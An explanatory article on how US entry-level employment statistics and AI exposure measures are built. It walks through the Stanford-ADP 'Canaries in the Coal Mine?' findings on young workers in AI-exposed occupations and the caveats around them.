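# What entry-level employment statistics show about AI adoption and job creation

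## How entry-level employment and AI exposure are measured

Entry-level employment is paid work at the start of a career. Statistics on it have drawn unusual attention since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from text and can then write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. Firms have long given beginners this sort of work, such as routine coding, first drafts and replies to customers. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people in their early twenties in the United States has grown more slowly in occupations with many such tasks than in other occupations, and in some it has fallen. Economists disagree about how much of this change was caused by AI.

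The disagreement persists because ChatGPT's release coincided with other changes that affected hiring. Within about three years, American white-collar employers moved much of their work out of the office, hired heavily as the pandemic eased, faced the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades and then got access to language models. A review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, adds that occupations also differ in their exposure to tariffs and their reliance on immigrant workers. The causes are especially hard to separate in software. A software firm in 2022 had probably overhired, depended on cheap capital, let its staff work from home and did work that a language model can help with. If it then stopped hiring graduates, any of the four could be the reason.

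### What the records count

Payroll records come from companies such as ADP, which pay staff on behalf of other firms. They list each employee's age, job title and pay. They are available within weeks and large enough for researchers to study narrow groups, such as programmers aged 22 to 25. But ADP's records cover only its clients. Because clients come and go, researchers may keep only the firms that stayed throughout the study period, which excludes companies founded during that period and any entry-level workers they hired. The Stanford economists who reported a drop in young workers' employment in exposed occupations used such a fixed set of firms, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

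Employer tax records cover far more people. American employers report each employee's wages to their state every quarter, and the Census Bureau combines the state files into a database called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics. Researchers can use it to follow one person from employer to employer and through spells without work. According to Equitable Growth's guide to official data, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, the records arrive four to six months late, omit independent contractors, and give the industry but not the occupation. Researchers can therefore count 23-year-olds at software companies but cannot tell which of them are programmers.

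The Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, records age and occupation and includes people without jobs. It produces the official unemployment rate, which counts people without work in the survey week who looked for it during the previous month, so it leaves out graduates who have given up looking. A larger problem is the sample, which Brookings notes is too small to split narrow age groups by AI exposure with much confidence, and fewer households respond than a decade ago. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are published sooner, but people without recent work usually cannot claim, so they are a poor guide to how many graduates are looking for a first job.

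Job postings appear daily and describe the work in detail, but a posting doesn't mean that anyone was hired. Equitable Growth cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost" jobs that the employer never meant to fill. Jobs filled internally or through personal connections may never be posted online. The government's monthly survey of openings, hires and separations avoids ghost jobs because employers report to it directly, but it covers only about 16,000 workplaces and doesn't break the data down by occupation.

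Researchers also gather online CVs from networking sites such as LinkedIn. A CV lists the job titles and dates of a whole career, so it can show who entered a junior role and where they went next. But people write their own CVs and update them late, and office workers post them more often than warehouse workers. Most CVs lack a birth date, so researchers estimate age from the year of graduation or leave it out of the analysis.

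"Entry-level" can refer to young workers, usually those aged 22 to 25, or to junior roles, which require little experience whatever the worker's age. A 24-year-old can be a senior developer after six years of coding, and a nurse who retrains at 40 starts in a junior role. Entry-level employment is measured mainly by age in payroll files, tax records and household surveys, and mainly by seniority in job postings and CVs. If firms started filling junior roles with older career changers, employment of young workers would fall while the number of junior roles stayed the same.

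The stock of employment is the number of people who hold jobs on a given date, and the flows are the hires and separations that change it. Suppose an employer has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. In an ordinary year, 25 of them turn 26, 15 leave and the employer hires 40 more, so the stock stays at 100. If the employer cuts hiring by a quarter, to 30, and dismisses nobody, it will have 90 young workers a year later. Layoff statistics would not capture this decline. The stock falls quickly because a quarter of the workers age out of the group each year, and a cut in hiring has the same effect whether AI or something else caused it.

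### Which jobs AI could affect

American official statistics do not let researchers observe which workers use AI and follow what happens to their jobs. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI and also holds the wage records, but Equitable Growth notes that it has not linked the two. Most studies therefore begin with AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

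*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known AI exposure score. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The score is based on O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Each task is rated E1, E2 or E0. E1 means that a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. E2 means that the model alone could not, but software built on it could. All other tasks are E0. Human annotators rated the tasks using this rubric, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated them separately.

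To turn ratings into numbers, the authors gave E1 a value of 1, E2 a value of 0.5 and E0 a value of 0. The half weight stands for the extra investment that a firm must make before it has the software. They then averaged over the occupation's tasks, and tasks that O\*NET lists as core counted double:

exposure = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights

Here is the calculation for a simplified customer service representative, with invented tasks and ratings.

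| Task | Rating | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' written questions | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarise each call for the file | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Find an order and correct it in the company's system | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inspect returned goods at the counter | E0 | 0 | 2 |
| Draft standard letters | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restock the leaflet stand | E0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted values add up to 6 and the weights to 10, so the occupation scores 0.6. This is the paper's beta score, which gives E2 half weight. The paper also reports alpha, which gives E2 no weight and would be 0.5 here, and zeta, which gives E2 full weight and would be 0.7. In GPT-4's ratings, the average occupation scores 0.34 on beta and a quarter of occupations score above 0.5, so this invented clerk would rank high. Employment researchers typically rank all occupations by score and divide them into quintiles, from least to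 most exposed. This discards the distances between scores, so two occupations with nearly equal scores can land in different quintiles.

GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed 81% of the time on the strictest question, whether a task is E1. But each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning that many E1s at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 on E1 and 0.59 on beta, the half-weighted score, which is a reason to prefer beta. Eloundou and colleagues report other problems. The annotators knew language models well but not the occupations, small changes in the rubric's wording shifted GPT-4's answers, and barbers came out as fairly exposed because the score ignores how much each task matters to the job. GPT-4 rated mathematicians 100% exposed. The task lists also have faults. Equitable Growth reports that an O\*NET occupation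 is based on 71 observations on average and that some of the data go back to 2006.

A more fundamental limitation is that exposure scores don't show whether AI will increase or reduce employment. If a task takes half the time, a firm may halve its staff, produce twice as much with the same staff, or hire more people because the service became cheaper and demand grew. The scores also don't show whether firms will adopt AI. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main exposure measures and objected that they measure what is technically feasible but omit the costs, laws and habits that determine how fast anyone adopts it.

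Measures of observed AI use are based on what people ask AI systems to do. The Anthropic Economic Index, from the company that makes the Claude models, classifies samples of users' conversations and matches them to O\*NET tasks. This relies on actual behaviour rather than guesswork, but it covers only one company's customers and does not identify their occupations. Someone who asks for help with their own tax return therefore adds to the apparent AI use of tax preparers. Exposure and observed use also rank occupations differently, and Brookings notes that several clerical occupations are high on exposure and low on use.

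Researchers can also ask workers whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample and recorded AI adoption by detailed occupation and task. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption between occupations, but "far from all". An exposed quintile therefore includes occupations where AI is used daily and others where it could be used but isn't. If AI reduces junior hiring where people use it, this mixture will usually obscure the effect. It can also cause a slump in an exposed occupation that hardly uses AI to be wrongly attributed to AI.

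Exposure measures also disagree with one another. A score that Felten and colleagues published in 2018 had almost no relation to the new ratings once Eloundou and colleagues accounted for other earlier measures and pay. Two studies that reach different conclusions about "exposed" workers may therefore cover different workers.

### Comparing groups over time

A fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations is not enough to show an effect of AI, because employment may have fallen everywhere. Researchers usually address this with a difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. The numbers below are invented, and each group's employment in November 2022 is set to 100.

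| Group | January 2022 | November 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed occupations | 104 | 100 | 90 |
| Young workers, other occupations | 99 | 100 | 105 |
| Older workers, exposed occupations | 99 | 100 | 108 |
| Older workers, other occupations | 99 | 100 | 110 |

After November 2022, the employment index for young workers fell 10 points in exposed occupations and rose 5 points in other occupations, so the difference-in-differences is −15. The kept-pace gap expresses the same divergence as a percentage. If exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, their index would be 105, and the actual figure of 90 is 14% lower. Neither measure is a count of lost jobs. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes an estate agent lowers the index for exposed occupations and raises the index for the others, and both changes widen the gap even though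 the graduate has a job.

Exposed occupations may, however, have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI or age. A triple difference accounts for this by subtracting the same comparison among older workers. Older workers gained 8 points in exposed occupations and 10 elsewhere, a difference of −2. Subtracting that from the −15 for young workers leaves −13, which excludes anything that affected exposed occupations equally at all ages.

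A confounder is another cause that affects the same occupations as AI and can be mistaken for it. The triple difference removes only confounders that do not affect young workers disproportionately, and few shocks affect all ages equally. When a firm freezes hiring because borrowing has become expensive, its older staff stay, but it does not hire the young people it otherwise would have. If such freezes were more common in exposed occupations, the triple difference would count them as an effect of AI. It also assumes that AI does not affect the employment of older workers. If AI makes experienced workers more valuable and firms hire more of them, the estimate grows even if no young worker loses out.

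The January column shows that young workers' employment had already fallen 4 points in exposed occupations and risen 1 point elsewhere in the ten months before ChatGPT's release. That 5-point gap had grown by half a point a month, and older workers show no such gap. A difference in movement that starts before the event under study is called a pre-trend. If this one had continued at the same rate, the gap would have reached 18 points in the three years after November 2022 even without any effect from AI, and the actual figure was 15. A pre-trend need not continue, and a hiring slump that began for one reason can go on for another. But a study whose data start in November 2022 cannot detect a pre-trend, so researchers plot the gap for each month or quarter from well before the event.

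### The timeline, and who uses AI

The table sets the undisputed order of events beside the best-known American estimates of AI adoption. The share of firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to employers every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives the growth rate behind the 2024 and September 2025 figures, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reprints the later series. The share of workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks employed adults under 65 whether they use generative AI for their job.

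| Date | Event | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Offices close and remote work spreads; interest rates near zero | | |
| 2021 to early 2022 | Pandemic hiring boom | | |
| March 2022 | Federal Reserve starts raising rates | | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| July 2023 | Last rate rise, to 5.25–5.5% | | |
| September 2023 | Census Bureau first asks about AI | 3.7% | |
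| September 2024 | First rate cut | about 6% | 31% (November) |
| September 2025 | Rate cuts resume | just under 10% | |
| November 2025 | Census Bureau broadens its question | 17.3% | 40.7% |
| May 2026 | | 20.6% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | | 23.2% | 40.5% |
| October 2026 | Census Bureau rewords its question again | 25.0% | |

Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT's public release, and most firms that now use AI adopted it years later. Economists therefore dispute whether adoption came too late to explain the first falls in hiring.

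The jump in the firm column in late 2025 is mostly an artefact of a change in the survey question. The Bureau had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", then changed this to "any of its business functions", which include accounting and marketing. Allen, an economist writing for the Federal Reserve, found that when the wording changed, the reported rate rose by about half in professional services and more than doubled in manufacturing. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term was formerly AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name has made no visible difference so far.

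*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported adoption among workers at 45.2% in May 2026. By August, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the worker survey, put it at 40.5%, while the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI kept rising. A single quarterly reading is not enough to establish that workers are giving AI up.

A quarter of firms use AI, compared with some 40% of workers, and firm size accounts for a good part of the gap. The Census Bureau counts a bakery with three employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and employ 27% of the workforce, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. In Willison's chart, 41% of firms in the largest size group used it by early October 2026, against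 23% of firms with one to four employees. Weighting firms by their employment therefore raises the rate, from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

Firm size cannot fully explain the gap between the firm and worker surveys. Firms that said they used AI employed 32% of workers, but 41% of workers told the worker survey in November 2025 that they used it at work. The two surveys cover slightly different people, but some workers must be using AI at firms that answered "no", perhaps without telling anyone. Allen doubts that such hidden use is still common enough to matter much and suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau are thinking of more substantial uses than an employee editing an email. About a tenth of these firms answer that they do not know. Senior executives give much higher figures. In a survey by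 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in the same month, the firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the government form, but they are also under pressure to report that they have embraced AI.

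The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. But the data come from Ramp, an expense management company, and SIEPR notes that Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms and do not represent businesses in general. The Census Bureau's survey remains the better source for the share of firms that use AI, and the worker survey is the better source for the share of workers who do.

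All of these rates count a person or firm as a user even if they use AI very little. *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI in their job at least occasionally, but only 28% did so daily or weekly. By the Harvard tracker's estimate, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved them about 2.1% of working hours. Averages that low do not rule out a large effect on beginners in a few occupations, where use may be many times higher, but they make a large effect on young workers across the whole economy harder to believe.

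## American payroll records from 2021 to 2026

The best-known evidence on young workers and AI comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Three economists at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published a study of these records, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", in August 2025. A year later they issued a revision that follows employment to June 2026. The title refers to the birds miners once carried to warn them of gas, and it suggests that AI may affect beginners before other workers.

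*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI across the economy. But employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. That gap has widened since the paper's first version. It comes from less hiring rather than more departures, and it is largest where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to get help with them. Base pay has barely changed. The paper presents these findings as descriptive facts that do not establish how much of the change AI caused.

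### The sample

ADP runs the payroll of firms that employ more than 26 million people. The study covers only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's November 2025 version, between 250,000 and 350,000 of these were aged 22 to 25. A second, smaller panel follows firms from January 2018 to show what happened before ChatGPT.

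The fixed panel includes only firms that survived for five and a half years, so it favors successful ones. Employment in the panel grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while American payroll employment grew 3.1%. In a sample that firms could enter and leave, total employment fell 3.7%, but the pattern by age and exposure to AI stayed much the same.

The panel has few firms with fewer than ten employees. Compared with the country as a whole, it has more manufacturing and wholesale trade, fewer shops, hotels and restaurants, and more workers in exposed occupations. The jobs missing from the panel may have moved to firms outside it, such as start-ups. A large government survey that covers all employers shows a much smaller gap up to 2024.

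Missing job titles are a further weakness. ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standard titles to occupations, but about 30% of workers have no recorded title. The authors left these workers out of earlier versions of the study, but in the revision they assign each one the last known title or, if there is none, the next one on record. This change affects the estimated fall more than the authors' phrase "slightly larger declines" suggests. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell 8% when the authors left out workers without a title, 7% when they used only the last known title, and 12% when they used both rules.

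Part of that difference may come from how the second rule fills in missing job titles. A later record can supply a title that was missing in November 2022, but not one missing in June 2026, when the data end. The rule therefore adds workers to the start of the period and none to the end. This would lower measured growth in every quintile, so it should distort the gap between quintiles less than it distorts the fall. The least exposed quintiles grew under all three treatments.

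The paper's exposure quintiles are based on the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues, using GPT-4's ratings. Each quintile holds a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers in each varies. On the public dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP, the most exposed quintile held 38.3% of workers in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6.4%. Chief executives are the largest occupation listed in the most exposed quintile. Other large ones include customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. The largest in the least exposed quintile are warehouse labourers, cleaners and forklift drivers.

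The payroll records are confidential, so other researchers cannot rerun the study, though they can download its results by occupation. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab and has the right to check the paper for confidential information.

### From an 11% fall to a 19% gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three. With November 2022 set to 1, the two groups ended at 0.89 and 1.10. The kept-pace gap compares them:

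gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

The 19% is therefore a gap between exposed occupations and those that AI affects least, not a fall in jobs. The number of young people working in exposed occupations fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. The rest of the gap, nearly half of it, arose because employment grew in the occupations that AI affects least.

Total employment of young workers has stagnated because job losses in the most exposed occupations were slightly larger than the gains in other occupations. The two most exposed quintiles employed about 57% of the age group in November 2022, so their 11% decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. The other occupations employed 43% and grew 10%, which added back about 4%. The net loss is about 2%, close to the recorded 1.9%. Employment of every older age group rose over the same period, by as much as 11% for workers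 aged 35 to 40.

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment on the dashboard in November 2022, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. Employment at all ages in the panel grew about 6%, compared with about 4% in the most exposed quintile. These totals alone suggest only a mild slowdown in exposed occupations.

The decline extends beyond one or two large occupations. Young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the occupations in the least exposed quintile and in about 30% of those in the most exposed. Software developers are the best-known case. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022. The number of young customer service representatives also fell, while the number of young health aides grew faster than the number of older ones.

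### Older workers

The paper also compares individual occupations. It calculates the percentage change in each occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026, then subtracts the average for the least exposed quintile from the average for the most exposed, weighting occupations by size. This comparison leaves out the three middle quintiles and, in the main version, uses the firms present since 2018, so it does not reproduce the 19% exactly. The first column of the table gives the result by age, in percentage points. The other two columns cover how people use AI in each occupation, which is discussed below.

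| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed quintile | Per standard deviation of automating use | Per standard deviation of complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

In the first column, only the figure for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. A triple difference that used workers aged 35 to 40 as the older group would give −18.0, almost the same as the simple comparison. Workers in their late thirties did not experience the change seen among young workers in the same exposed occupations. The remaining possible causes are those that mainly affect young workers, which include hiring freezes as well as AI.

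The gap also remains when the technology sector is excluded. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap for young workers is 19.3 points, compared with 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. This counts against explanations that apply only to software, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom there and a 2022 US tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. Under five other measures of exposure, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13%.

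### How the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the study gave different headline figures. The version of August 2025 reported a relative decline of 13%, with data to July 2025, and the version of November 2025 reported 16%, with data to September. It is tempting to read 13, 16 and 19 as one rising series, but the first two figures come from a different calculation. They are estimates from a regression that compares young workers within the same firm:

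log(expected employment) = firm-quintile effect + firm-month effect + quintile-month gap

The firm-quintile effect accounts for the normal make-up of a firm's staff, such as a bank employing more clerks than cleaners. The firm-month effect, which economists call a firm-time effect, removes anything that changed employment of all the firm's young workers by the same proportion in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. The remaining differences show whether firms reduced their young staff in exposed occupations by more than their other young staff.

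The regression in the November 2025 version showed a decline of 15 log points, which converts to a fall of 14%. The published headline figure of 16% slightly overstated the decline because it is the amount by which the less exposed group stood above the more exposed one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the kept-pace gap because it "requires no modeling choices". That gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

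The within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile has weakened. The revision uses a better list for matching ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores, fills in missing job titles, and adds almost a year of data. Under the original rules about which firms to include, the estimate shrank from −11.7 log points to −5.3, with a p-value of 0.26. If exposed and unexposed young workers had fared alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The estimated decline for the second most exposed quintile grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. With looser rules, which admit many more firms, both quintiles show significant declines, of 6.8 and 11.3 log points.

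These results leave two problems. First, the second most exposed quintile now does worse within firms than the most exposed one, which would not be expected if AI were simply replacing beginners. Second, the revision moves the headline from a measure that shrank to one that grew. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, acknowledges that the sensitivity of the results raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

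Both measures have drawbacks. If AI leads a software company to hire fewer young people of every kind, firm-time effects absorb the decline, and the regression leaves out a real effect of AI. The kept-pace gap includes that decline, but it also includes the effects of anything else that hurt software companies.

### Hiring, departures and pay

Hiring and departures are measured separately. A worker counts as a hire when they appear at a firm where they were not employed the month before, and as a separation when they disappear from a firm. The hiring and separation rates are the twelve-month totals of each, divided by the headcount a year earlier.

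Hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile of occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been replacing their young staff with AI, separations should have risen in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The difference between the most and least exposed occupations arose in hiring, where a gap opened after 2022.

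A general slump in hiring could produce a similar pattern. Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, attributes the troubles of entry-level applicants to a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market (Fortune, 2026). This explanation fits AI-exposed occupations especially well because many of them require a degree. More of their workers therefore start at 22 or later, so the number aged 22 to 25 depends heavily on each year's hiring.

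As a hypothetical example, suppose employers normally hire 50 young people a year for every 100 they employ in exposed occupations, but only 30 per 100 in other occupations, because many workers there started at 18. If all employers cut hiring by a fifth, exposed occupations lose 10 hires per 100 young workers and the others lose 6, so a gap opens even though no employer treated exposed jobs differently.

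The paper responds that the divergence also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both cases, exposed and other occupations are more similar in how much they depend on new hires. This response is reasonable, though the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is small and its numbers fluctuate. The paper also argues that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than that group's normal turnover would explain.

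Annual base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, at all ages. These averages could be misleading, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving and better-paid staff. The study therefore examined people who stayed in their jobs separately from new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, for both older and young workers. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relation to exposure.

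The flat starting pay is some evidence against young people having lost interest in exposed jobs, since employers short of applicants would normally have to offer more. It is little evidence about AI either way, because firms that want fewer workers, for whatever reason, often hire fewer people and leave pay alone. Base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the pay in well-paid exposed occupations than elsewhere, so total pay may have changed in ways that base pay doesn't show.

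### Automating and complementary use

Exposure scores do not distinguish between AI that does a person's work and AI that helps the person do it. The study drew that distinction using the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and by type of use. In automating use, a person hands over a whole task, such as formatting a technical document, or reports errors back to Claude until the result works. In complementary use, the person drafts something with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check finished work.

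One regression includes measures of each occupation's automating use, complementary use and overall use, all in standard deviations, a unit of how widely occupations differ from the average. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, with the other two measures held constant. This association fades with age, to 3.6 points in the late twenties and close to nothing after 40 (see the table above). Complementary use had no clear association for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. With newer releases of the index, from September 2025 to April 2026, the automating-use figure for the youngest group was 8.4 points.

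The paper presents this age pattern as its most direct evidence on how AI might be reducing employment. It is hard to see why higher interest rates would hit young workers hardest in the occupations whose tasks people delegate to Claude. Still, the measures are rough, because Claude does the classifying and the index records what Claude's users ask for, not what employers have automated. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the most complementary use included chief executives and registered nurses but also general repair workers. Many occupations low on that scale have almost no recorded use of any kind, though excluding the occupations with the least use gave similar results.

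Using AI to automate tasks is also common in office occupations, such as accounting and reception work. The regression does not control for education, so the 10 points may partly reflect other changes affecting young office workers.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

The paper offers an explanation for why AI might reduce hiring of beginners without affecting their older colleagues. It distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, courses and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from watching others. A new accounting graduate knows the rules for recording a transaction, while a colleague with fifteen years' experience also knows which clients' figures to doubt. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge than at tacit knowledge, and codified knowledge is most of what a beginner has to offer.

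As a test of this, the language model GPT-5.4-mini read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and scored each from 1 to 10 on how much it relies on each kind of knowledge. Among young workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that scored above average on codified knowledge than in those that scored below average. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that scored above average on tacit knowledge.

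The first of these results depends on education. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, codified knowledge no longer has a significant association with young workers' employment. This is unsurprising, since the model that scored the occupations was told that codified knowledge is the kind taught through education, and its scores largely track how many graduates an occupation employs. The result for tacit knowledge and experienced workers still holds after controlling for education. The evidence therefore supports the explanation of why older workers have done well better than the explanation of why young workers have done badly.

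The November 2025 version offers other explanations that do not depend on this distinction. AI may let an experienced employee do work that once needed several assistants. A firm that needs fewer people may also find it easiest to leave junior posts unfilled, because that avoids dismissals. Firms have always been reluctant to train beginners who may soon leave for a competitor, so they may welcome a way to avoid training them.

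### The education control

The gap between the most and least exposed quintiles remains 15 to 18 points after controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and for remote work. But controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree reduces the estimate for young workers from −0.18 to −0.09, or from about 18 points to 9. In the panel that starts in 2021, the same control reduces it from 19 points to 6, and the smaller estimate is not statistically significant.

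The control compares occupations that differ in exposure but employ similar shares of graduates. Such pairs are scarce because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, while no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a college share above 35%. The estimate is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 points to +1. The data are compatible with both a gap as large as the original one and no gap.

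The interpretation of the smaller figure depends on why education matters. Education could be a confounder. Young graduates in these years spent part of their school or university education in the pandemic, and employers may have found them less well prepared. Demand for graduates may also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In either case, young workers would lose ground in graduate occupations, most of which happen to be exposed to AI, and the 9-point estimate would be closer to the truth than the 18-point one.

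AI could also affect hiring through education. If language models replace the knowledge that people acquire in college, AI should reduce hiring in graduate occupations in particular, and controlling for education removes part of that effect. On this view, 18 points is the better estimate. The paper treats the two figures as the ends of a range.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. The same divergence appeared among workers aged up to 30. Poor preparation among graduates cannot easily explain the decline among tellers and office clerks, most of whom have no degree.

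In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, but occupations more exposed to AI did only slightly worse than less exposed ones. This fits poorly with the AI explanation, under which exposure should matter in graduate jobs too. However, graduate occupations differ less in exposure, so any effect would be harder to detect. Together, the results for graduate and non-graduate occupations suggest that education explains the decline least well in non-graduate office work, although public discussion has mostly been about graduates.

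### Before ChatGPT

In the panel that begins in 2018, employment trends in AI-exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT's release. Office workers kept their jobs during the pandemic more often than people in shops, kitchens and factories, so young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile between 2018–19 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points.

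The paper divides that fall into two parts. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain and returned exposed occupations to their old relative position by about November 2022. The remaining 17 points took them below it. The paper argues that if the whole decline had been a return to normal, it should have stopped at the old level. It continued for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates had stopped rising and then began to fall.

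This is a good argument against a simple reversal of the pandemic boom, but a weaker one against a longer decline that began in 2020. The first 13 points of the decline took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 a month. On average, exposed occupations fell behind no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. A return to normal may have ended about when AI began to have an effect, so that two separate declines look like one. But this explanation requires a coincidence, and the two-year baseline is too short to show what normal was.

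In November 2025 the authors wrote that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, though they noted slower growth in the most exposed quintile from around 2020. In the revision they treat that earlier slowdown as a main reason for caution about AI's role. One finding from the November version still supports an AI effect. When the authors sorted occupations by observed AI use instead of exposure scores, the most affected groups grew about as fast as the others until 2022 and fell behind only afterwards.

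Because of the length of the decline, the authors favour lasting changes over the business cycle as the explanation. They name AI as one possible cause, along with disrupted schooling and remote work.

### Differences between places, and later months

If AI is responsible, the decline should be greater where people use it more. ADP conceals the identity of its client firms, so the researchers could not match them to records of AI adoption. Instead, they grouped states by Claude use relative to workforce size. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use.

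The direction is what we would expect if AI were the cause, but states with many Claude users also differ from the rest in other ways. By region, the fall was 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The West has much of the technology industry, where hiring slowed for several reasons at once.

The public dashboard, which Stanford and ADP update monthly, extends the record beyond June 2026. Its sample of about 25,000 firms changes slightly with each update because a firm needs five years of records to be included. The dashboard applies no controls. When it opened in June 2026, ADP's chief economist reported that since ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had shrunk by 3.8% a year in highly exposed occupations and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. Over three and a half years, a 3.8% annual decline compounds to about 13%, close to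 the paper's 12% for the most exposed quintile.

Richardson wrote in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that the dashboard had already shown AI's effects on software development and customer service. The Stanford lab is more careful and describes the dashboard as measuring a correlation.

Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026, the first month after the paper's data end, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 across all occupations was 1.3% lower than a year earlier. Employment at all ages in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, after a 0.2% fall in Richardson's June figures. That change is too small to indicate a turn in either direction. In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the decline among young workers in exposed occupations as still deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age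 34.

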